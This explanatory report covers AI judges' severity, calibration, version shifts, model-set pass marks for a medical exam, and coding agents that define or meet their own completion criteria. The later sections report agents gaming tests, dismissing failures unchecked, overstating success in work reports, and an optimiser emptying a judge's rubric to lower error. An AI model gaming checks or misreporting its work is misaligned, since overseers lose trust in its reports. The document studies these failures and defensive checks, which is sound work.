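Severity may matter less for choosing between judges. When Sunkavalli ranked the judges by their agreement with human scores, correcting for severity changed the order no more than chance could. The test could detect only large reversals, so smaller ones remain possible. Sunkavalli also predicted that a general impression of an essay would affect the judges' marks for separate skills more than it affects trained raters' marks. The first comparison narrowly supported this, but a fairer one on the same essays suggested the opposite, and the question is still open.

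### Who fails at 600

Sunkavalli added the tests of pass marks and remedies after registering the study, so they are exploratory. The main test used Amazon's Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap judges, which scored the Portuguese essays 148 points too low on average. Measured against the human scores with a pass mark of 600, it wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%.

The simplest way to calibrate the judge is to have people score some essays, find how far the judge's scores fall below theirs on average, and add that amount to all its scores. With 100 human-scored essays, this cut false fails to 10% but raised false passes to 16%, so the share of wrong verdicts fell from 57% to 26%.

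Adding 148 points to every score and keeping the pass mark at 600 would pass the same essays as leaving the scores alone and lowering the pass mark to 452. Correcting for a grader's constant severity therefore has the same effect as moving the pass mark. Whoever chose 600 without measuring Nova Lite's severity had not really chosen how good an essay must be to pass.

Whether the corrected bar is better depends on how much worse a false pass is than a false fail. If it is k times as bad, the average loss per essay is 0.56 + 0.01k with the uncalibrated judge and 0.10 + 0.16k with the calibrated one. The two are equal when k is about 3. A school that considers false passes nine times as bad would lose less with the uncalibrated judge (0.65 against 1.54), although that judge's strictness is accidental. The school would do better to measure the judge's severity and then deliberately raise the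 pass mark, using labelled essays to decide how far.

Calibration leaves many errors because it removes only the consistent difference between a judge's scores and the human scores. Averaged over the twelve judges, the typical error (the root-mean-square difference from the human score) was 191 points without calibration, 167 with 10 human-scored essays and 160 with 100. Most of the improvement came from the first ten essays. The remaining error is disagreement about particular essays, some of which is the human markers' fault. Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted, even after calibration.

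The gap may also vary with the quality of the essay. On average, the judges gave the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points more than the human markers did, and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Part of that is an artefact. Some essays are in the weakest group because a human marker scored them too low, and almost any second marker would score them higher.

Sunkavalli avoided this problem on the English essays by grouping them by one rater's scores and measuring the judges against the other's. The judges were still relatively harder on good essays in two of the four sets, but the pattern disappeared in one set and reversed in the other. When the gap varies, the average gap across all essays can be wrong at the pass mark, so it makes sense to include plenty of borderline essays in the calibration sample.

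The starkest contrast between AI judges and a human rater comes from a set of English essays scored from 1 to 6. Sunkavalli put the pass mark at 4 and used one trained rater's scores as the standard. The other trained rater wrongly failed 4% of all essays, while the uncalibrated AI judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86%, with a median of 66%.

The human rater had trained on that scale, whereas the AI judges had only a condensed scoring guide, and a tight limit on reply length left them no room to reason before giving a score. Judges that write out their reasons first might do better. Still, a developer who relied on a short scoring guide and a sensible-looking pass mark could fail most of the students who deserved to pass.

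Scoring each essay several times and averaging the results doesn't fix this. On the Portuguese essays, a judge's repeated scores for the same essay typically had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Averaging three scores reduces that to 43/√3, or about 25 points. But Nova Lite's average gap of 148 points is present in every repetition, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Random variation was already a small problem, since nine of the twelve judges met Sunkavalli's standard for consistency with a single scoring, and the other three needed only two.

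### When a new version moves the bar

A school could measure its AI grader's severity and adjust the pass mark to match, but both figures could be out of date a year later. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays, and in all five the average score shifted by more than chance could explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, which had scored them 45 points higher than Sonnet 4. Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. Llama 4 Maverick scored them 71 points lower than Llama 3.3, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored them 19 points lower than Opus 4.5.

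If the school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups of equal ability, its records would show a sharp fall in writing standards. Recalibrating the new version on 100 human-scored essays would correct this false decline, usually to within 13 points.

To detect such a shift, the school could keep a fixed set of essays, score them with both versions and test whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. With 20 essays, this check would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, with a false alarm in about 5% of cases. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions would take about 100 essays. The check is cheap because it needs no human scores, but it can't show which version is closer to the right standard. The school should also save the old version's scores, because providers withdraw models, as happened with Sonnet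 4 during the study.

Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would shift while agreement with human scores stayed level, but agreement, measured by weighted kappa, also changed in four of the five pairs. A developer who tracks kappa therefore has some chance of noticing an update. With 20 essays, though, it would detect even the 133-point shift only 77% of the time, and it wouldn't show whether the new version was harsher or more lenient.

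In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common belief that newer AI judges are stricter. They had twelve judges score 348 research proposals based on machine learning conference submissions. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. All twelve judges ran on a commercial platform, so changes to the platform's software could have caused some of the shifts in scoring. Zhang and Yang ruled this out for three pairs of models by downloading fixed copies.

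The other two pairs had problems that a constant correction can't fix. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each. Any pass mark on those scores would pass nearly all the proposals or fail nearly all of them. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend testing a new judge on a small sample before switching to it, and rejecting it if its scores bunch up like this.

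Of two hosted models, the newer GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations. They put the same proposal on opposite sides of the cut-off in 33% of cases. Calibration reduced this disagreement rate to 19%.

### Harsh on essays, lenient on proofs

The judges in Sunkavalli's study were mostly too strict, but judges of mathematical proofs tend to be too lenient. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts graded more than 1,300 proofs that AI models had written for university-level problems. At a pass mark of 0.9 out of 1, the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. All seven judge models passed more, from 72.2% for DeepSeek-V3 to 90.2% for Llama 4 Maverick.

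Llama 4 Maverick passed about three quarters of the proofs that the experts had failed, but it gave lower scores than the human markers in both languages in Sunkavalli's study. It is therefore a mistake to call a judge strict or lenient without naming the task.

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', partly because its errors cancelled out. It wrongly failed 12.3% of the good proofs and wrongly passed 39.6% of the bad ones. Its overall pass rate was therefore 0.677 × 0.877 + 0.323 × 0.396, or about 72%. A developer who compared only the pass rates would think DeepSeek-V3's standard was nearly right and miss how many bad proofs it passed.

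The direction of the error also varied within mathematics. In combinatorics, the most lenient judge scored proofs 0.36 points too high on average. In complex analysis, two judges scored them about 0.15 points too low. Gonzalez and colleagues think this is because experts accept proofs that leave out routine steps, while the models mark them down. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter instruction, to penalise proofs that relied on advanced theorems without deriving them, its scores matched the experts' about as well as before.

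Judges were even more lenient with comments on students' code. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on checking AI-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. Most models accepted over 96% of valid comments but rejected less than 25% of invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but also accepted the fewest valid ones, 83.8%. Over 90% of the comments were valid, so a judge that accepted nearly everything still looked accurate overall.

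One plausible reason for the difference is that a proof or a comment on code can look fine despite a mistake, so a judge that misses the mistake will pass bad work. An essay rarely has one decisive mistake, so the judge has to decide how many points a middling argument deserves. The models in these studies usually gave fewer than people did.

AI judges can apply the same pass mark differently even when their instructions define it in words. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), three models reviewed 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The instructions defined a 4 as just below the acceptance threshold and a 6 as just above it. For the 100 papers that the conference had rejected, the median score was 4 from human reviewers, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but 6 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Conferences reject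 some good papers for lack of space, so their decisions are an imperfect standard, but that doesn't explain why the models differed, since all three read the same papers with the same instructions.

Human examiners also sometimes disagree about how strict to be, so choosing a judge means choosing one standard over another. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 models grade answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar exam. The official rules don't specify how to grade an answer that reaches the right conclusion but omits the section of the law that decides the case. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

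Of the 26 models, 22 scored in or near the lenient range, and none consistently matched the strict examiner. The problem arose in only a handful of answers, so the exact split among the models is weak evidence. If an exam board chooses the judge that agrees best with the examiners on average, it will usually adopt the majority's reading. The strict examiner may be right that a lawyer must cite the deciding section, but the board would have rejected that view without discussing it.

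## Language models setting the pass mark of a medical exam

Software marks multiple-choice exams against a key, so no grader can be too harsh or too lenient. How much a candidate must know to pass then depends on the difficulty of the questions and on the pass mark. Many exams use the same mark every year, such as 60%. *Enhancing standard setting*, a guide for exam judges, explains that competent candidates may then fail when the questions happen to be hard, and weak ones may pass when they happen to be easy. Medical schools therefore often ask a panel of experts to set a new mark for each exam. Researchers in the United Arab Emirates recently gave this job to five language models and compared their marks with those of ten teachers.

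### The Angoff method

Panels usually set the pass mark by a method that William Angoff proposed in 1971. Each judge imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass, known as the minimally competent candidate, and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. Yim and Shin (2020), in *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, had nursing professors picture 100 such candidates. A rating of 80 meant that the professor expected 80 of them to answer the question correctly. The pass mark is the average of all the ratings.

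Here is an invented example with three judges and three questions.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Judge's mark | 63.3 | 60.0 | 61.7 | **61.7** |

A mark of 61.7% on three questions is 1.85 correct answers, so a candidate needs two to pass. If the school replaced question 3 with an easy one that the judges rated 85 on average, the mark would rise to 76.7%, or 2.3 correct answers, and a candidate would need all three. The mark would rise because the exam is easier, even though the imagined candidate is the same.

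Modified versions of the method give the judges something extra, such as the answer key, past results or a chance to discuss and change their ratings. The resulting pass marks can be far from the customary ones. Yim and Shin's panel set marks of 74.4 and 76.8 for two practice versions of the Korean nursing exam, which has a fixed pass mark of 60. About 96% of candidates pass the real exam, so either the practice questions were easier or the professors expected more of a new nurse than the exam requires.

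The hard part for judges is imagining the minimally competent candidate. *Angoff anchor statements* points out that the usual definition can be circular, because this candidate is the one who just meets the standard, and the standard is whatever that candidate can do. According to *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*, judges may have very different people in mind.

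### Ten teachers and five models

The comparison of teachers and models comes from *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-three second-year medical students took the exam, which had 120 questions on subjects such as biochemistry, genetics and pharmacology.

The ten teachers had two hours of training, then rated every question independently. They had the answer key, and a spreadsheet of the students' past grades to keep their estimates realistic. The training defined the minimally competent candidate as a student who studies an average amount, knows enough for a borderline pass and struggles to score above the mark. This definition is also circular, and it doesn't specify what a second-year student needs to know about biochemistry.

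The models were versions of GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Claude and MedGemma, Google's medical model. Each received the same questions, answers and grades, along with slides explaining the method and an instruction to act as a faculty expert. None saw the teachers' or other models' ratings. The paper lists GPT-5.4 and MedGemma 1.5 among its methods, but its results refer to GPT-5.2 and, in one place, Med-PaLM 2, so anyone repeating the study couldn't be sure which models to use.

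| | Ten teachers | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pass mark (%) | 69.13 | 68.94 |
| Range of individual marks (%) | 59.23 to 81.21 | 66.18 to 72.15 |
| Reliability (G coefficient) | .738 | .823 |
| Students passing | 52 of 73 (71.2%) | 52 of 73 (71.2%) |

Before applying the pass marks, Kassab and colleagues subtracted about 4.5 points from each to allow for measurement error in the students' scores. That left 64.67% for the teachers and 64.48% for the models. They report perfect agreement between the two panels on which students passed, but the two marks could not have produced different results, because both require 78 correct answers on the 120-question exam (64.67% is 77.6 answers and 64.48% is 77.4).

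A school that relied on one model instead of the average of five could get a different result. After the same deduction, GPT's mark would require 75 correct answers and DeepSeek's would require 82. The teachers' marks varied far more, from 66 to 93, which is a good argument against letting one teacher set the mark.

Kassab and colleagues also tried a mark of 68.2%, which requires 82 correct answers instead of the panels' 78, and five more students failed. That mark came from a formula based on the score of a student near the top of the class. They present it as stricter than both panels' marks even after the 4.5-point deduction, but the formula can give at most 70% before the deduction and about 65.5% after it, so they evidently didn't apply the deduction. With it, the mark would have required 77 correct answers, one fewer than either panel's.

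### Why matching marks are weak evidence

Kassab and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two panels' ratings across the 120 questions, but this doesn't prove that the panels are equivalent. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.21 to 2.91 points, and 2.91 points is about three and a half questions. To show equivalence, a school would have to decide in advance how large a gap it could tolerate, then check that the whole interval falls within that limit. This interval would fall within a limit of 3 points but not 2.

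The interval is also too narrow for the purpose, because it reflects only the variation between questions. A different panel of ten teachers or five models might have set a different mark. Kassab and colleagues estimate the typical error from the choice of judges at 2.33 points for the teachers and 1.28 for the models. Together these give a standard error of √(2.33² + 1.28²), or about 2.7 points, for the gap between the panels, so the true gap could plausibly be more than 5 points in either direction.

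The models' higher reliability is easy to misread. The G coefficient measures how consistently a panel separates hard questions from easy ones:

G = V_q / (V_q + V_d / n)

Here V_q is how much the ratings vary between questions, V_d is how much the judges disagree about particular questions, and n is the number of judges. This gives 126.36 / (126.36 + 136.24/5) = .823 for the models and 58.94 / (58.94 + 209.50/10) = .738 for the teachers.

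Like correlation, G doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same amount. If every model had rated every question 10 points too high, G would still be .823, but the pass mark would be about 79% instead of 69%. Kassab and colleagues also report a coefficient that counts differences in the judges' overall strictness (.692 for the teachers and .815 for the models), but an error shared by all the judges wouldn't affect it either. They acknowledge that the models may agree because they have similar training data and designs, and they don't treat consistency as evidence of validity.

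A valid pass mark would separate students who know enough from those who don't, but there is no correct mark to check it against, though some experts write as if there were. In a critical review of the Angoff method, Ricker treats close agreement among judges as reducing the uncertainty about where the true mark lies. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods*, a teaching text from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, discusses a definition that doesn't require a true mark and describes standard setting as a procedure for making a judgement rationally and explicitly.

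The definition that assumes no true pass mark fits the exam better. The students' results don't show whether a barely competent student is one who scores 60% or one who scores 70%. That depends on what the school thinks students must know before they go on to the next year, which agreement among judges can't establish.

Exam results can at least show whether a panel can tell which questions are harder. The models' ratings had a correlation of .55 with the share of students who answered each question correctly, compared with .44 for the teachers. This is the study's best evidence that the models were judging the questions and not just producing plausible numbers. But the comparison uses the whole class, not borderline students, and Kassab and colleagues did not test whether the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

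### How well models know what students find hard

Other research gives more reason to suspect shared errors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had more than 20 models estimate the difficulty of questions from four sets of exam material. For the 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each attempted by more than 300 medical students, the rank correlation between the models' estimates and the real difficulty averaged only .13, and the best model, GPT-5, reached .36. The models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results, and the advanced models tended to overestimate what students could do.

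An Angoff judge has to imagine a weak candidate, and models do this unreliably. When Li, Chen and colleagues told models to play a weak, average or strong student, the roles affected their estimates inconsistently. Averaging each model's estimates over all the roles raised the mean correlation across the four sets from .28 to .35.

Newer models are better at ranking questions by difficulty, but they still tend to rate them as too easy. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested 12 models on 201 questions from the same licensing exam and 158 from the US exam for physician assistants. Claude Opus 5 did best, with rank correlations of .443 and .488. The models rated difficulty as a percentile, so accurate ratings would average about 50. Without guidance, the five commercial models' averages ranged from 12 to 39.

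One of the harder questions asks which condition in a patient's history rules out a copper contraceptive coil. The answer is Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the body. The question takes almost no reasoning, but candidates who never learned this fact are likely to choose a more familiar danger sign, such as a past blood clot. A model that knows the fact may rate the question as easy. When Xiong and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 study questions along with their real difficulty and write a guide to judging them, the guide included a warning against rating a question as easy because the fact seems elementary to a language model. With such guides, the commercial models used a wider range of ratings, but all five ranked the questions by difficulty less accurately on both exams, either slightly or clearly.

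A judge who thinks the questions are easier than they are will overestimate the borderline candidate's chances of answering correctly and set the pass mark too high. The models in the United Arab Emirates didn't set a higher mark than the teachers, possibly because Kassab and colleagues gave both panels the class's past grades. Those grades could have pulled both averages towards the same number, however well the judges understood the questions. Xiong and colleagues, in contrast, told their models almost nothing about the candidates.

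The models' accounts of their ratings fit this explanation. DeepSeek identified borderline students by grades near the pass threshold. MedGemma used the difficulty of the questions and didn't describe a student, while Grok listed mistakes a weak student might make. The models gave these accounts only after producing their ratings, so the accounts are weak evidence of how the models arrived at the numbers. Kassab and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with and without the grades. Running each model several times would also show how much its mark varies, which can't be determined from their single run of each.

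A model that repeats its answers is not necessarily right. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two questions candidates would find harder. Gemma 3 27B made the same choice 82% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the physician assistant questions, but it was right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

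### Naming a threshold for one's own scores

The exam in the United Arab Emirates was a favourable case for letting models set a pass mark. The models didn't grade anyone and had no stake in who passed. They were given past grades but none of the students' answers, so they couldn't fit the mark to this exam's results. They also had no control over the final decision, and the teachers' ratings were available for comparison. Even so, Kassab and colleagues conclude that their findings don't support using models on their own for high-stakes exams.

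A judge model that chose the pass mark for its own scores, such as 70 out of 100 for a set of essays, would lack most of these safeguards. A limited search found no experiment in which a judge model did this, either before or after seeing the scores. In the closest work, the judge doesn't choose the threshold. In *BenGER* (2026), a judge model grades answers to German law problems, but a federal regulation sets the pass mark at 4 points out of 18. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates how good a piece of work must be before a judge gives it a particular score, but it infers these cut points from the judge's scores rather than asking the judge to name them.

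Human panels sometimes choose a pass mark after seeing results, and this can make a large difference to how many people pass. Kim, Kang and Park (2022), in *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, asked 14 doctors to set a mark for the Korean medical licensing exam, which 3,305 people had just taken. The doctors used a simpler form of the Angoff method, deciding only whether a borderline candidate would get each question right or wrong. Their first mark was 217 out of 320, which 88.2% of candidates would have reached. They then saw the estimated pass rate and one another's votes, discussed them and voted again. After five rounds the mark was 198 and the pass rate 95.1%, so about 230 more candidates would have passed.

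The lower mark may well be the better one, since specialists can easily expect too much of a new doctor. But the doctors discussed the pass rate as well as the questions, so the study doesn't show whether they changed their minds about the candidates or just didn't want to fail so many. Kim and colleagues also used the Hofstee method, which explicitly takes failure rates into account. Each panel member states the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they would accept, and a formula combines these limits with the actual scores. This method gave a mark of 208 before the Angoff discussions and 204 after the second Angoff round.

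An experiment on judge models could separate the two influences. One group of models could set a threshold from the rubric alone, a second after seeing sample work, and a third after also seeing how many pieces would pass. Researchers could then apply each threshold to new work that people had already judged, and count the false passes and false fails. If the third group set lower thresholds only when the work came from its own model family, that would be evidence of self-preference in setting thresholds, which none of these studies could have detected.

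## Coding agents that agree on what counts as done

In the exam study, the models set a pass mark for other people's answers. Some coding agents help decide how to test their own work. These agents are language models that can write files, run programs and check the results for hours without a person stepping in. Such jobs need a rule for when the work is finished, and the simplest is to let the agent decide.

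### A contract before each stage

In March 2026, Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a system in which two agents first agree on what counts as done. A person writes one to four sentences about the application they want. A planner agent expands them into a specification, a generator agent builds one feature at a time, and an evaluator agent clicks through the running application as a user would.

Before the generator wrote any code for a stage, or "sprint", it proposed what to build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a "sprint contract". The evaluator later tested the application against this contract. It also graded the stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. The stage failed if any grade fell below its threshold.

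In the main trial, the planner started from a one-sentence prompt for a program for making retro video games and wrote a plan with 16 features over ten sprints. The contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The planner had deliberately left out technical detail, because a mistake there would spread to everything built on it, so the contracts had to supply that detail.

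People still decided much of what counted as passing. Rajasekaran wrote the original grading dimensions for an earlier experiment on web page design, and gave extra weight to originality and overall design, where Claude was weak. That evaluator also received scored examples so that its grades would match Rajasekaran's taste. For whole applications, Rajasekaran adapted the dimensions and repeatedly corrected the evaluator's instructions. The agents chose the features and the specific tests in each contract. It is unclear from the post who chose the number for each threshold, so the agents may have set that part of the pass criterion themselves.

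One weakness is that the generator drafts its own tests, so it could propose an easy test for a difficult feature. Only the evaluator's review can prevent this. Models also tend to leave requirements out of the rubrics they write, and an evaluator built on the same model may not notice what is missing.

The finished game maker worked, apart from some rough physics and a wall that blocked the way through one level. A single agent with the same prompt produced games that didn't respond to the controls. But the three-agent run cost over 20 times as much and had a planner and an evaluator as well as contracts, so the comparison can't show how much the contracts helped. The evidence is also limited to a few runs, which were judged by their own author.

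*Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar contract on five tasks. The evaluator scores the generator's proposal from 0 to 1, and 0.8 is enough to pass. For a blog post, the evaluator flagged that the plan had no step for making charts, and the revision raised the score from 0.70 to 0.88. For a dashboard, the plan still scored only 0.78 after three rounds. The software adopted the generator's version anyway, so a generator that doesn't reach the threshold in three rounds still has its terms accepted.

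The software originally also required the evaluator's explicit approval. The evaluator often gave a score of 0.8 while withholding approval, so the developers dropped the approval requirement and kept the score. They don't report testing whether the score or the approval was more accurate, and the change made contracts easier to pass.

It is safer if the agent that does the work doesn't also draft the contract. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) describes a system that works on proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A planner writes the contract and a generator carries it out. If the evaluator fails the work, the coordinating agent is not allowed to question the verdict or ask the generator to try again.

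### Faults found and then excused

Rajasekaran found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst for design, where no test can determine whether the work is good. A separate evaluator helped, but in early runs it found real faults, decided they weren't serious and approved the work anyway.

A contract can't prevent this. The evaluator judged how serious the fault was after seeing the work, and deciding that the fault didn't matter in effect lowered the standard without changing the written criteria.

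To correct this, Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds the grading seemed reasonable, and the evaluator reported faults precisely enough for the generator to fix them. It still missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features. Rajasekaran both tuned the evaluator and judged the results, so the post can't show how often another user would have disagreed.

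When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the sprints, and the evaluator tested the application only after the generator finished building. The new model could work for over two hours without dividing the job into stages. In a four-hour run that cost $124, it built a music production program. The evaluator called it a strong app but found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and later that the record button captured no sound. Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone. The newer model could work without the stage-by-stage contracts, but a separate check still found important faults.

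*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how lenient models are towards their own work. Models wrote software patches and rated them for correctness from 0 to 10. The accuracy of the ratings was measured by AUROC, the chance that a random patch that passed its tests was rated higher than a random one that failed. The AUROC was 0.99 when the patch appeared in a fresh conversation as something the user had supplied. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's own previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply.

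The ratings rose mostly for incorrect patches, and giving the models more room to reason didn't consistently help. Simply telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect. This supports grading in a fresh conversation, even with the same model. A developer who chose a threshold by testing the judge on other people's code would also set it too low for an agent that rates its own.

Running tests doesn't solve the problem if the agent also writes them. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, added features to software in stages. Each stage had written acceptance criteria, but the researchers kept their tests hidden. The agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4% of all stages that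 did.

Even when the agents' checks covered every acceptance criterion, 45% of stages failed. Most of those failures followed an earlier stage whose failure the agent hadn't noticed, but a test can also address the right requirement and expect the wrong result. In 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agents dismissed the failure as unrelated or older than their changes 321 times, but they had run the test on the original code to check this claim in only 23 of those cases.

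In an example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), GPT-5.4 tested an email-processing function using only messages that the program had already seen, so the correct result was 0. The test still passed when the researchers replaced the whole function with a line that returns 0. Because a test like this proves nothing, the number of criteria in a contract is a poor guide to how demanding the contract is.

### A finishing condition that the user sets

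Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a /goal command that lets the user decide what counts as done. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the user states a condition, such as all the tests in a folder passing. After each turn, a separate, smaller model reads the condition and the conversation and classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible. This model can't substitute an easier condition. If the condition isn't yet met, Claude continues. If it is impossible, the software ends the goal and records a failure.

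Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) explains that the command lets the user define success, so Claude doesn't have to decide what is "good enough" and risk stopping too early. One example asks for a score of at least 90 from Lighthouse, a tool that rates web pages, with a limit of five tries. The user chooses the number and Lighthouse produces the score, so the model has little to decide about whether the work is done.

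This works only if the user can say what they want. Osmani (2026), in *Practical Loop Engineering*, points out that the checking model checks the work against the stated rules and doesn't assess whether it is good. A goal such as "keep going until this UI design is good" doesn't suit it. Rajasekaran's evaluator was built to judge that sort of goal, which is why it needed so much human correction.

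The checking model also can't run commands or open files, so it relies on what Claude has put in the conversation. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), overstated success accounted for 69.3% of the inaccurate claims. One agent raised a default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested only 100. A model that read only the agent's report could easily have accepted it.

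Anthropic's guide recommends conditions that Claude's output can demonstrate, such as a test command that finishes without an error. It also recommends limits on what Claude may change along the way. Without a rule against editing the tests, an agent could meet the condition by weakening them. The guide suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns". Read literally, this clause counts running out of turns as meeting the condition, so users should check which part was met.

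### When an optimiser can reach the bar

A contract or a /goal condition usually governs one job. The risk is greater when a system produces many versions and keeps the ones that score best, because this selects for scoring errors as well as good work. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions, and the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest score will be about 9 points too high.

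A simple formula shows what changes if the bar can also move. Let q be the true quality of the work, e the judge's error in its favour and b the threshold. The margin by which the work passes is

m = q + e − b

An optimiser that observes only m can raise it by improving the work or by finding work that the judge overrates. If it can also influence the criteria or the threshold, it can raise m by lowering b. That may take much less effort than improving the work, and the reported margin looks the same.

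Fixing the pass criteria stops a coding agent from changing them, but the agent can still meet them without doing the intended work. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild an interactive table as a library that other programs could reuse. Agents without access to the researchers' 222 tests built real but incomplete libraries, which passed 148 to 189 of the tests. In 12 other runs, the agents could run the tests but not read their code. Eleven of these runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of the eleven the agent put at least one major function directly in a demonstration page, where the tests would find it, and left the library's version unused or missing. One run produced no library at all. The tests were accurate but didn't measure whether anyone could reuse the result.

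*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser that could rewrite the criteria a judge model used to rate code from 1 to 5. The optimiser edited the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. One edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the software recorded a 3 each time. Because a constant 3 was closer to the references than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system chose the placeholder as its best rubric, and only a human review caught the mistake.

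The case comes from several months of work with ten evaluation suites, nine on legal and commercial documents and one on code. Wahi lists eleven kinds of failure. Some were errors of judgement. One judge scored a program 4 out of 5 for robustness even though it leaked memory until it crashed, while a human expert scored it 1. Another judge failed an agent for flagging an illegal three-year contract term instead of a stray semicolon.

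Optimisation made such errors worse. A software bug had labelled a contract that lacked required tax clauses as compliant, so the optimiser deleted correct tax rules to match the label. In another case, it filled explanations with terms that the judge scored highly. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding defects.

Wahi also spent six rounds trying to make the code judge agree with the reference ratings. The third column shows each percentage as a number of repositories (code collections) out of 54.

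| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches (of 54) | Exact matches (%) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 46.3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 44.4 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 46.3 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added verification steps | 24 | 44.4 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for leaks in interface code | 23 | 42.6 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 51.9 | 0.57 |

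Wahi concludes that rewording a rubric achieves little and that constraining the order of the output works better. The counts make this less certain, because the first five rounds differ by at most two repositories and the last round beats the first by only three. Each figure also comes from a single run, and people rated only 15 of the 54 repositories, while a model calibrated to their ratings rated the rest. Asking for reasons first still takes little enough effort to be worth trying.

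The main recommendation is to let fixed checks overrule a judge model's approval, and never the reverse. Agents work where they can't reach stored answers. With access to those answers, some had scored 100% on a suite where their honest score was 68.1%. No model may both propose and apply a change, a separation of duties that companies also use. Software rejects any change that adds too many examples or edits, tells the agent to read files, or breaks the required output format. If a suite is large enough, some cases stay hidden from every model that proposes or reviews changes. Wahi also plants cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

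Wahi counts 13 changes that these checks rejected or reversed in about 50 rounds. In six of them, a judge model had approved the change before a retest showed that it made results worse. One of the six cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The count of 13 is a little generous because it includes the empty rubric, which a person caught. In the two suites with free-form answers, a judge model decides which cases pass the retest, so the retest still depends on a model's judgment.

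### Moving the bar on purpose

Developers who replace their criteria or judge for a good reason still need to compare old and new systems by one standard. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends saving old versions of the system for this purpose. Suppose an agent scored 60 under the old judge and its successor scores 75 under a new one. If the old judge gives the successor 64, then

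75 − 60 = (64 − 60) + (75 − 64)

so 4 points of the rise reflect a change in the work and 11 reflect the change of judge. Even the 4 points may be misleading if the developer used the old judge to select the successor. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore recommends a different judge or rubric for reporting the final result.

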